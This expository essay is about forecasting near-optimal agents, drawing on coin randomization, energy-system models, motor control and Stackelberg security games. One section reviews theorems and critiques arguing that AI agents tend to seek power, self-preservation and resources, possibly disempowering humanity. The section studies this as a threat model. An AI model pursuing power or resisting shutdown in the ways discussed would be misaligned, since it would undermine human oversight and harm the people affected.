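The value of a random device can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose that an agent must take one of two options and gets H if the predictor guesses wrong and L if the predictor guesses right. The predictor is right about the agent's ordinary picks with probability r, but only half the time about a fair coin. Using the coin raises the agent's average by

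(r − ½)(H − L)

Choosing by coin flip is worth $500 to someone who values life at $1,000 and faces a Death who never errs. The coin is worth $250 if Death is right 75% of the time. It is worth nothing if he is right half the time, because the agent's own picks are then as unpredictable as the coin. In the Adversarial Offer, the coin turns a buyer's average loss of 25 cents into an average gain of at least 50 cents. Someone who would otherwise have declined the offer gains only the 50 cents.

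People may overestimate how random their own choices are. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost, or about 62% of the rounds that had a winner. A real random device would help a person playing against an opponent like that.

The formula assumes that the predictor can't foresee the device's outcome and doesn't punish its use. If Death can predict the coin toss, or the seller empties both boxes for anyone who tosses a coin, buying the coin is a waste of money. The coin may also be unnecessary if a better option exists. When Olympus is available, using a $1 coin to choose between the two cities yields $499 on average, while climbing Olympus is worth $500 even if the agent dies there as predicted.

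Random tie-breaking also doesn't help when nobody gains from the forecast, as with the shopper's identical cans of soup. It does harm when the other party is trying to cooperate. If a Hanabi player tossed a coin before each hint to decide what it meant, their partner wouldn't know how to interpret it.

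## Predicting what all near-optimal policies share

A shared property is a feature that every policy in the near-optimal set has. A predictor can forecast it without knowing how the agent breaks ties. For example, if a traveller flips a fair coin to choose between Damascus and Aleppo, no one can predict which city she will choose, but anyone can predict that she will be in one of the two. Testing whether a particular property is shared takes only two optimizations, while searching through billions of near-optimal policies for one would be infeasible.

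### The exclusion test

The predictor first finds V*, the value of the best policy, and then V⁻, the value of the best policy that lacks the property. The loss from doing without the property is

L = V* − V⁻

All near-optimal policies share the property exactly when L is greater than the tolerance ε, because every policy without the property then falls outside the near-optimal set. Otherwise, the best policy without the property is itself near-optimal.

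Suppose a driver has to deliver a parcel across a river. The trip over the nearest bridge has ten stages with three roads at each, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 routes. The quickest takes 30 minutes. The roads at each stage differ by at most three seconds, so even the slowest of these routes takes no more than 30.5 minutes. The next bridge is far downstream. To test whether all good routes cross the near bridge, the predictor deletes it from the map and asks the navigation software for the quickest route again. That route takes 38 minutes, so avoiding the near bridge adds L = 8 minutes. If the driver never takes more than 5 minutes longer than necessary, he will cross the near bridge. Deleting one of the roads at the third stage adds at most three seconds, so the predictor still can't say which of those roads he will take.

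Proving that all near-optimal policies share a property is harder than proving that they don't. A single good route that avoids the bridge rules the property out. But a search that finds no such route may have missed one, so the predictor needs a guarantee that none exists. A rough bound can provide that guarantee. If every route over the downstream bridge is at least 36 kilometres long and the speed limit is 60 kilometres an hour, each takes at least 36 minutes, which is too slow to be near-optimal.

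The prediction is weaker if the driver stays within the tolerance only on average. If he avoids the near bridge on a share q of his trips, he loses at least 8q minutes per trip. In general,

q ≤ ε / L

If his average loss is at most 2 minutes, he may avoid the bridge on up to 25% of trips. The predictor can then say that he crosses it on at least 75% of trips, but not that he will cross it tomorrow.

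The test also requires the right objective, the right list of feasible actions and a tolerance that the predictor can justify. A driver who likes a café by the downstream bridge may have a good reason to go that way. If the map omits a ferry that would get him there in 31 minutes, the result may be wrong for the driver even though it is correct for the map. The predictor could base the tolerance on the time he lost on earlier trips, but has to set it before seeing which route he takes. Errors in the estimates also reduce the margin. If each route's estimated time could be off by 2 minutes in either direction, the true L could be as small as 4 minutes, less than the 5-minute tolerance.

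### What a low-cost power system needs

Energy planners apply this test to large models of electricity systems. Such a model normally returns only the cheapest plan, but the public may prefer a slightly more expensive one with fewer pylons or wind turbines. In 1982 Brill, Chang and Hopkins described modeling to generate alternatives, a technique for finding very different plans that score nearly as well as the best.

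*The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (Neumann and Brown, 2019) used it to find out what low-cost European electricity systems have in common. The paper's model divides the continent into 100 regions and a year into 4,380 two-hour steps. It calculates how much wind, solar, gas, storage and transmission capacity to build, and where, to meet demand at the lowest annual cost. The cheapest system without carbon emissions costs €246 billion a year. Offshore wind supplies more than half of its electricity, onshore wind 24% and solar 16%.

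Neumann and Brown then turned the cost into a constraint,

cost ≤ (1 + ε) × lowest cost

and searched for the smallest and largest capacity of each technology among the plans that satisfy it. If the smallest capacity is above zero, every such plan includes the technology. They used eight values of ε from 0.5% to 10%, and emission cuts of 80%, 95% and 100% from 1990 levels. With two searches for each of eight groups of equipment, that made 384 optimizations, which took 6.5 hours each on average. For the system without emissions, the results were:

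| Feature | Smallest tested cost increase that allows a plan without it |
|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 4% |
| Offshore wind | 7.5% |
| Solar panels | 10% |
| Wind of either kind | None up to 10% |
| Hydrogen storage | None up to 10% |
| Some expansion of the grid | None up to 10% |

Batteries were not essential either. A plan can leave out one kind of wind power or the other, but every plan within 10% of the lowest cost has more than 500 gigawatts of wind in total, about two thirds of the cheapest plan's total. Someone who tested each technology separately could wrongly conclude that a plan can leave out both kinds of wind.

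Even a very small cost tolerance leaves a lot of freedom in the design. Spending an extra 0.5%, or about €1.2 billion a year, lets the capacity of onshore wind vary by around 200 gigawatts in either direction. Within 10% of the minimum cost, the transmission network can range from barely larger than today's to almost twice its size.

Neumann and Brown also looked at the plan with the least grid expansion within 10% of the lowest cost. One of the few major lines it kept was a link of up to 15 gigawatts between northern and southern Germany, which they call a no-regret investment. That plan alone doesn't prove that the link is essential, because another plan within the 10% limit might build more lines elsewhere and leave this one out. The exclusion test would minimize the capacity of this line alone.

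Dubois and Ernst (2021), in *Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems*, minimized lines individually in a model that treats each European country as a single point and requires a 99% cut in emissions. They define a necessary condition for ε-optimality as a statement true of every feasible plan within the tolerance. "The plan includes at least c gigawatts of solar" gives a different condition for each c. Only the true condition with the largest c is worth reporting, since it implies the other true ones. Minimizing solar capacity within the tolerance finds that c.

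At tolerances above 2.5%, no single line had to expand, but the network as a whole still needed roughly 60 terawatt-kilometres of new lines at the larger tolerances, compared with 146 in the cheapest plan. (A terawatt-kilometre is a terawatt of capacity over one kilometre.) Similarly, plans could leave out solar or onshore wind, but even at a 20% tolerance they needed at least 600 gigawatts of wind and solar together, compared with 862 in the cheapest plan.

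The two models give different results for offshore wind, which remained necessary in Dubois and Ernst's model at tolerances up to 20%. This may be partly because their model caps onshore wind at 447 gigawatts and cannot build hydrogen storage. Dubois and Ernst also warn that a necessary condition may no longer hold when the model's parameters change. Neumann and Brown's later *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (2021) therefore considers uncertain costs as well as a tolerance.

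Other researchers try to describe the whole near-optimal set. Pedersen, Victoria and colleagues' *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020) first finds the set's boundaries and then samples plans from inside them. *G-ORACLE* (2026) is a geometric method for exploring all near-optimal designs quickly. Samples can show which features tend to occur together, but how often a feature appears depends on how the researchers drew the samples. So if 80% of sampled plans include batteries, that doesn't mean the system Europe builds has an 80% chance of including them.

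A forecaster would also need evidence that governments keep costs within the tolerance. Dubois and Ernst cite Evelina Trutnevyte's 2016 argument that cost-optimal scenarios poorly approximate how energy systems actually change. Her study of British electricity, which Neumann and Brown include in their review, considered costs up to 23% above the optimum. Neumann and Brown's results show what a cheap system requires, but they don't show that anyone will build one.

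### Errors that an optimal controller leaves alone

A person reaching for a cup can't follow an exact path, because muscles are noisy and the noise disturbs the movement in every direction. Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, argue that an optimal controller corrects only the deviations that interfere with the task. Correcting a harmless deviation takes effort without helping the task, and it may add new errors, since stronger muscle commands are noisier. Harmless deviations therefore build up while the controller keeps removing the harmful ones.

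To make this exact, let v(x) be the lowest expected cost still to come when the body is in state x. Todorov and Jordan call a deviation Δx redundant if

v(x + Δx) = v(x)

For a broad class of tasks, the optimal controller ignores small deviations that don't change the cost, and tends to correct other small deviations more strongly the more they raise it. In one simulation, two points started 20 centimetres apart and had to stop at the same place, which could be anywhere. They always stopped close together, but where they stopped varied considerably from trial to trial.

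Suppose a person moves a cursor whose position is the average of her two hands' positions. She wants to minimize c² + (u₁² + u₂²)/8, where c is the cursor's final error and u₁ and u₂ are the corrections her hands make. If her left hand drifts 10 millimetres too far right, the cursor is 5 millimetres off. The best response is to move both hands 4 millimetres left, which leaves an error of 1 millimetre. Correcting the cursor equally well with the left hand alone would require moving it 8 millimetres and would double the effort term, (u₁² + u₂²)/8. If her left hand drifts 10 millimetres right and her right hand drifts 10 millimetres left, the cursor is on target and she should correct neither hand.

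Diedrichsen (2007), in *Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation*, tested this situation with ten people, who held a robotic device in each hand and made 10-centimetre reaches. In one session, each hand moved its own cursor to its own target. In the other, the hands made much the same movements but shared one cursor at their average position. On half the trials, one device pushed a hand sideways. Only that hand corrected when there were two cursors, but both hands did when there was one, starting 190 milliseconds into the movement.

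When the devices did not push, the sideways endpoints of the two hands had these correlations:

| | One shared cursor | Two cursors |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor visible | −0.81 | −0.22 |
| Cursor hidden | −0.44 | −0.18 |

A negative correlation means that when one hand ended too far left, the other tended to end too far right, so their errors partly cancelled. If both hands vary equally and have correlation r, the standard deviation of their average position is √((1 + r)/2) times that of either hand. This ratio is 31% for r = −0.81, compared with 71% for uncorrelated hands. A forecaster could therefore predict the cursor's final position much more precisely than that of either hand. Similarly, a language-model agent's sequence of tools may be easier to predict than its wording.

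But people still partly correct harmless errors. In *Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* (Keyser, Ramakers and colleagues, 2018), nine people reached for a target that was either 1 centimetre or more than 30 centimetres wide. Vibrating an arm muscle during the reach made the arm seem off course. People's corrections were 34–37% weaker with the wide target than with the narrow one. In ordinary reaches, the sideways standard deviation of the endpoints was 0.9 centimetres for the wide target and 0.6 for the narrow one. A forecaster who knew only that every point on the wide target was equally good might have expected a spread of many centimetres.

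One possible reason is that some fast reflexes don't depend on the task. Another is that the hand must come to rest at the target, so correcting some of a sideways drift early saves effort later. In that case, the remaining corrections may be optimal.

Practice can also reduce variation that the task permits. Osu, Morishige and colleagues (2015), in *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory*, found that people's hand paths became stereotyped as they learned to reach through several set points. Rácz and Valero-Cuevas (2013), in *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables*, report that people holding an object in a three-finger grip actively control features that don't matter to the task.

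A wide spread in directions that don't affect the task also doesn't prove that a person is selectively correcting errors. *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* shows that tensing opposing muscles in advance can produce the same pattern without any sensory feedback. A predictor can work out from the task's cost function which errors a good performer has to limit, but has to observe the performer to find out how much the rest varies.

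### Counting objectives

The exclusion test can still work if the predictor has only a short list of possible objectives. The driver may want the quickest route or the one that uses the least fuel. If the near bridge passes the test under both objectives, the prediction holds whichever one he has. But if he might instead want to avoid tolls and the near bridge charges one, the predictor can no longer be sure.

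Without any such list, near-optimality implies very little, because suitably chosen rewards can make almost any behavior optimal. Turner and colleagues take a different approach and count the reward functions for which each action is optimal. Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left road leads to outcome A. The right road leads to a junction where the agent can choose outcome B or C. It cares only about the final outcome, and no two outcomes are equally good. There are six possible rankings:

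| Ranking, best first | Optimal road |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | Left |
| A, C, B | Left |
| B, A, C | Right |
| B, C, A | Right |
| C, A, B | Right |
| C, B, A | Right |

Going right is optimal for four of the six rankings. The general theorem relies on symmetry, which here means that swapping the labels A and B turns what the left road offers into part of what the right road offers. Each way of relabeling the states gives a version of a reward function. Turner and colleagues show that when a swap like this exists, at least as many versions of any reward function favor the action with more options as favor the other. They conclude that optimal policies tend to keep options open. If the right road took longer and the agent were impatient, the swap would no longer give an exact match, and this argument wouldn't apply.

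The theorem doesn't give the probability that a particular agent will go right. If its designer rewards A most 90% of the time, the agent goes left 90% of the time. Relabeling turns this designer into one who usually rewards B most and another who usually rewards C most. Two of the three designers therefore produce agents that usually go right, even though the real designer's agent usually goes left.

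The count also depends on how the modeler divides the outcomes. If A comes in three versions that differ only in the color of a lamp, and each version has an independent reward, the left road leads to three of the five outcomes and is optimal 60% of the time. A modeler who thinks lamp colors are irrelevant would leave them out and find that the right road is optimal most of the time.

Turner and colleagues measure a state's power roughly by the best score an agent could get from there, averaged over reward functions. If each outcome's reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1, outcome A averages 1/2 and the better of B and C averages 2/3, so the right road leads to more power. But they also prove that an action leading to more power isn't always optimal more often, because another action may reach some of the same outcomes sooner. For example, suppose one road leads to A, B and C, and another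 leads to D and E. The first gives more power, with an average best score of 3/4 against 2/3. But if a third road reaches A and B slightly sooner, a mildly impatient agent takes the first road only when C is best, about one time in five, and the second when D or E is best, about two times in five.

### Agents that are not exactly optimal

Near-ties weaken the prediction at the fork. Suppose again that the three rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the agent may accept any outcome within 0.1 of the best. It must then go right for 57% of reward functions and left for 24%. For the other 19%, either road is acceptable, and the agent's choice depends on its tie-breaking rule. Even if that rule always favored the left road, the agent would still go right for most reward functions. With a tolerance above about 0.17, it could go left for most of them under the same rule.

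Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorem to agents that need not be near-optimal. It covers any decision rule with an adjustable parameter, such as a reward function or a number. The rule is retargetable from A to B if swapping parameter values can turn settings that favor A into settings that favor B. In one example, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the rule produces A for 1 and B for the other five numbers. Swapping 1 with any of those five makes the rule produce B instead of A. A rule that always produces A, whatever its parameter, isn't retargetable.

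An agent that chooses outcomes partly at random can be retargetable too. Suppose one of the three outcomes at the fork has reward 1 and the others have 0, and the agent picks each outcome with probability proportional to exp(reward/0.5). If A has the reward, the agent goes left 79% of the time. If B or C has it, the agent goes right 89% of the time. The agent therefore favors the right road in two of the three settings, as a perfect optimizer would. This count doesn't show which settings a designer or a training process will produce.

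Small errors also leave large differences in power intact. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves a version of this for ε-optimal policies. At the fork, an agent that loses up to 0.1 through errors can still average at least 0.57 after going right, more than the 0.5 it could average after going left.

### What the theorems imply for actual agents

These theorems bear on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, because those means would help with a wide range of goals. He used this to support the view that a machine superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe by default. His critics mostly accept that power is useful, but question how well this predicts what an agent will do.

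In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would do. In his earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, he calls the agent Sia and supposes that we know nothing about what she wants. He finds that Sia's choices are biased towards, among other things, leaving less to chance and preserving her desires.

A bias of this kind can be small. Suppose Sia can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and that her values for the four outcomes are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two values, so it is less often extremely good. It is her best option 29% of the time, compared with 35% for each certain outcome. A predictor who knows only this should consider the coin toss her least likely choice, but can be only slightly more confident than if all three options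 were equally likely. A predictor who knows how Sia acquired her desires may be able to predict her choice much more accurately.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks the claim may have limited use for prediction. Without knowing an agent's final goals, a predictor can't always tell which option gives the agent more power. One option might bring money and another political influence, and which is more useful depends on the agent's goals. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would have whatever its goal required, so a predictor could rank absolute power above the other options without knowing the goal.

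Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates two claims that Bostrom combined: that certain things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goal, and that agents are likely to pursue those things. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the second is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one. More money would help most people with most of their plans, but few of them rob banks to get it. To predict that artificial agents will disempower humanity, one would have to show that they care so little about the consequences that they would do so to gain power.

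The theorems still hold under this objection, because in Turner and colleagues' work the reward function represents everything the agent cares about, so an optimal agent does whatever gives the most reward on balance. The dispute is over which reward functions real agents are likely to have, and whether those functions include penalties that break the symmetry. At the fork with evenly spread rewards, going right is optimal for 67% of reward functions. If every one of them also subtracted 0.5 for going right, perhaps because it meant harming someone, going right would be optimal for only 21%.

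## Planning around an agent with unresolved ties

A forecaster who can't tell which near-best action an agent will take may be able to change the agent's options so that one is clearly best. Game theorists study this in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and then responds. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling its guards with software based on these games. An attacker who watches long enough can learn how often guards visit each terminal, but not where they will be on a particular day.

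### Committing to a mixture

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm used the following game in 2006 to show the value of commitment. The leader chooses a row and the follower a column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players moved at once, the leader would play the top row, which is worth one point more than the bottom row whatever the follower does. The follower would play left, and the leader would get 2. If the leader instead commits to the bottom row, the follower prefers right, and the leader gets 3.

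The leader can do even better by randomizing. If the leader plays the bottom row with probability b, the follower expects 1 − b from left and b from right. The leader expects 2 − b if the follower plays left and 4 − b if the follower plays right.

| b | Follower's payoff: left, right | Leader's payoff: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 4 |
| 0.45 | 0.55, 0.45 | 1.55, 3.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.50, 3.50 |
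| 0.51 | 0.49, 0.51 | 1.49, 3.49 |
| 0.55 | 0.45, 0.55 | 1.45, 3.45 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 3 |

When the leader mixes evenly, the follower is indifferent, so the leader gets 3.5 if the follower chooses right and 1.5 otherwise. Raising b to 0.51 makes right strictly better for the follower and guarantees the leader 3.49. The leader gives up 0.01 to avoid the risk of losing 2.

Theorists have two standard ways of handling the tie. Let BR(x) be the set of the follower's best responses to the leader's strategy x. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, so the leader's value is

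max_x max_{j ∈ BR(x)} u_L(x, j)

where u_L is the leader's payoff. In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties against the leader, and the inner maximum becomes a minimum. The strong version always exists, but the weak one may not. In the example, a leader who expects bad luck in a tie wants b as close to 0.5 as possible but not equal to it, and no number satisfies both wishes.

### Why the best commitment often sits on a tie

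Exact ties are rare when payoffs vary continuously, but here the leader's optimization creates one. If the follower strictly prefers right at some mixture, the leader can shift a little probability toward whichever row gives the leader a higher payoff against right, and the follower will still play right. A mixture can therefore be uniquely optimal for the leader only if any such shift would change the follower's reply, which happens at a tie.

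Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove a general version in *Pure or Unstable*. They call a strong equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. If both players' payoffs come from continuous distributions, then with probability 1 the leader has a single best commitment, which is either a single action and stable, or a mixture of actions and unstable. The leader's loss from an unfavorable tie-break is usually not negligible. When the leader's payoffs are uniformly distributed between −W and W and W is large, the probability that the best commitment is a mixture and a bad tie-break reduces the leader's payoff by at most D is no more than a constant times D/W.

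Zero-sum games are an exception because any two replies that are worth the same to the follower are also worth the same to the leader. Such games have probability zero under the theorem's assumptions.

Many researchers nevertheless assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, and the move from 0.50 to 0.51 shows why. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that, for almost all payoffs, the leader can get as close as desired to the strong equilibrium's value even if the follower breaks every tie against the leader. But as Bulinski and colleagues stress, the leader has to play a slightly different strategy from the equilibrium one. The result therefore doesn't justify expecting 3.5 from playing exactly 0.5.

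### When a small incentive is not enough

The leader can't always break a tie in its own favor by changing its mixture. Suppose left always gives the follower 1, while right gives 1 if the leader plays the top row and 0 otherwise. The follower is indifferent if the leader is certain to play the top row, but any chance of the bottom row makes left strictly better, so no mixture makes the follower strictly prefer right. If the leader's payoffs are unchanged, the top row is worth 4 to the leader with a favorable tie-break and 2 with an unfavorable one. Only a payment from outside the game could make right the better choice for the follower.

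Random payoffs almost never produce such a tie, but linked options can. Bulinski and colleagues note that in security games with limits on what the defender can do, a tiny change may not induce the reply the defender wants. For example, if one patrol always covers two equally attractive gates together, adding patrols makes both less attractive by the same amount.

A leader with several followers faces a different problem, because a bonus for the choice the leader wants may not rule out other equilibria. Suppose two followers each choose A or B. They get 1 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ, while the leader gains only if both choose A. Both choosing A and both choosing B are Nash equilibria, because neither follower gains by switching alone. If the leader offers each follower a bonus of 1.5 for choosing A, both choosing B is still an equilibrium, since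 a follower who switches alone gets 1.5 instead of 2.

Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, argue that assuming a choice that favors the leader is reasonable with one follower, who loses nothing by making it, but can be disastrous with several. In their model, the leader plans for the worst equilibrium, including approximate equilibria, in which no follower could gain more than a small amount by switching. They include these because a tiny change in the leader's strategy can completely change the set of exact equilibria.

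### Followers who accept small losses

The commitment to 0.51 works only if the follower optimizes exactly. A follower who accepts losses of up to 0.1 may still play left, losing only 0.02, and the leader then gets 1.49. To rule out left, the leader must make it more than 0.1 worse for the follower than right, so 2b − 1 > 0.1. The leader therefore sets b just above 0.55 and gets just under 3.45.

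Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, generalize this calculation. For a tolerance δ, the follower may choose any response j in

BR_δ(x) = { j : u_F(x, j) > max_k u_F(x, k) − δ }

where u_F is the follower's payoff. A robust equilibrium maximizes the leader's payoff from the worst of these responses:

max_x min_{j ∈ BR_δ(x)} u_L(x, j)

The strict inequality excludes a response that gives the follower exactly δ less than its best response. With δ = 0.1, the leader can therefore play exactly 0.55 and get 3.45. If the set included such responses, there would again be no best commitment. Gan and colleagues prove that their version always has a best commitment.

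Robustness costs little when the leader can give the follower a strong reason for any response. They measure this with the inducibility gap Δ, the largest amount by which the leader can make each response, in turn, better than all the others. In the example Δ = 1, since the top row makes left better by 1 and the bottom row makes right better by 1. With both players' payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, their main theorem says that for δ below Δ,

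robust value ≥ strong value − δ/Δ

In the proof, the leader commits to playing the strong equilibrium's strategy with probability 1 − δ/Δ, and otherwise the strategy that makes the desired response better by Δ. In the example, the leader plays the even mixture 90% of the time and the bottom row 10% of the time, which gives b = 0.55. The theorem allows a loss of up to 0.3 on the leader's original scale, but the actual loss is 0.05.

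The leader's guaranteed payoff can drop sharply once the tolerance exceeds the gap. In the example, the robust value is 3.5 − δ/2 for tolerances δ up to 1, so it falls smoothly to 3. At any larger tolerance, the follower may choose any action, and the leader can guarantee only 2, by playing the top row.

Planning for every conceivable response would be far too cautious here. With a tolerance of 0.1, the robust commitment guarantees 3.45, while the top row guarantees only 2 and the strong equilibrium's even mixture only 1.5. But the robust commitment may be hard to find in large games. Gan and colleagues prove that even a close approximation is NP-hard to compute, so probably no method is fast for every game. Their exact method takes roughly twice as long for each response added to the follower's list.

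### Pirates guarding doors

Pita, Jain and colleagues had already tested robust planning on people in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (2010). Three computer-controlled pirates guarded eight doors, and a player tried to steal treasure from an unguarded one. Each door had its own rewards and penalties for both sides. Players started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents per point. Including follow-up experiments, 218 people played 2,960 games.

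The researchers compared a standard program, which assumed that players optimize exactly and break ties favorably, with a robust program, COBRA. COBRA assumed that players might accept a loss of up to 2.5 points, or about 38 cents, so three or four doors fell within the tolerance. A third program, MAXIMIN, allowed for players choosing any door. The table shows the first set of rewards, in games where players saw the exact probability of a guard at each door.

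| Program | Payoff it expected for the pirates | Pirates' payoff at the worst door | Players whose choice gave the pirates at least the expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.39 | −5.00 | 12.5% |
| COBRA, tolerance only | −0.36 | −4.58 | 70% |
| MAXIMIN | −1.63 | −1.63 | 100% |

The standard program's expected payoff was 0.39, but its actual average was −2.19, which is worse than MAXIMIN's guarantee. COBRA did better than the standard program here and with the second set of rewards. But 30% of players fell outside COBRA's tolerance, choosing doors that were worse for the pirates than it allowed for.

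The best result in this setting, −0.33, came from a version of COBRA that also assumed people partly believe the guards are spread evenly over the doors. In the first two sets of rewards, after players had seen at least five rounds of guarding, this version did significantly better than every other program. These tests therefore support combining the tolerance with this assumption more strongly than they support the tolerance alone.

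With the third set of rewards, where the worst deviation was less harmful, the standard program significantly outperformed all the others, including the robust ones, when players saw the exact probabilities. A version of COBRA with a new setting later averaged −1.35, compared with −1.5 for the standard program. In a fourth set, which was zero-sum, planning for the tolerance gave the same strategy as the standard program, as Pita and colleagues had proved it must.

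The experiment does not show why the players, who were engineering students, deviated. Some may have picked among doors that seemed about equally good, and others may have miscalculated. A robust plan guards against both as long as the follower's loss stays within the tolerance.

### Comparing the remedies

In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, a leader facing a follower with a tolerance of 0.1 could deal with the uncertainty in several ways. The payoffs below ignore the tiny extra amount needed to exclude a loss of exactly 0.1.

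| Remedy | b | Leader's payoff | What the leader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the follower 0.1 for playing right | 0.50 | 3.40 | Money the follower values |
| Make the follower value the leader's payoff too | 0.45 | 3.55 | Control over the follower's objective |
| Learn that the follower plays right whenever it is acceptable | 0.45 | 3.55 | Many observations and a stable rule |
| Plan for the worst near-optimal response | 0.55 | 3.45 | A reliable estimate of the tolerance |

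If both players value money equally, paying the follower an incentive of 0.1 lowers the leader's payoff by 0.1. Moving b from 0.50 to 0.55 creates the same difference between the follower's columns but lowers the leader's payoff by only half as much. The robust commitment therefore acts as an incentive large enough to cover the tolerance. Payment is more useful when no mixture can separate the follower's options. The payment may have to be much larger if the options are hard to compare rather than nearly equal, and the small-improvement test can reveal which is the case.

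**Specifying a secondary objective.** A leader who designs the follower, for example by writing its software, can tell it to break exact ties in the leader's favor. This doesn't reduce the follower's payoff, but it has no effect at b = 0.499, where left is already slightly better for the follower. To cover near-ties, the secondary objective needs some weight. Suppose the follower maximizes its own payoff plus 0.1 times the leader's. At b = 0.45, left then scores 0.705 and right 0.805, so right is better by the required 0.1, but the follower gives up 0.1 of its original payoff by playing right. A regularizer that penalizes distance from a trusted policy similarly gives up some of the original payoff to resolve near-ties.

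Adding a secondary objective to a model of the follower doesn't mean the real follower has that objective. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker--Defender Attrition Game* (2025) uses secondary criteria to select one equilibrium, but presents them as a convention and notes that another rule could change the players' later payoffs.

**Learning the tie-breaking rule.** A leader who expects the follower to cooperate only some of the time can average over the two cases. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) describes a model that gives the favorable response probability θ and the unfavorable one 1 − θ. If this holds at b = 0.45, the leader expects

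3.55θ + 1.55(1 − θ)

This is more than the robust 3.45 only if θ is above 0.95. Compared with the robust plan, the leader gains 0.10 each time the follower plays right and loses 1.90 each time the follower plays left. If the follower's choices are independent with a fixed probability, the leader would have to see it play right 59 times in a row to be 95% confident that θ exceeds 0.95. An opponent could also play right while the leader is watching and switch to left when the stakes are higher.

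Learning how an agent resolves ties is worth more when incentives are weak or expensive. For example, Li and colleagues suggest that a leader with several followers can plan for the equilibrium the followers usually reach, if the leader knows it, instead of the worst one.

To plan for the worst near-optimal response, the leader doesn't have to know how the follower breaks ties, but does have to know how large a loss the follower will accept. If the leader assumes 0.1 and plays 0.55 while the follower accepts losses of up to 0.2, the payoff can drop to 1.45. If the leader assumes 0.2 and plays 0.6 while the true tolerance is 0.1, the payoff is 3.4, which is 0.05 less than the leader could have secured by assuming the correct tolerance. In this game, a leader who is unsure of the tolerance should therefore overestimate it. Even an estimate of 1 would leave the leader with 3 if the true tolerance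 were 0.1.
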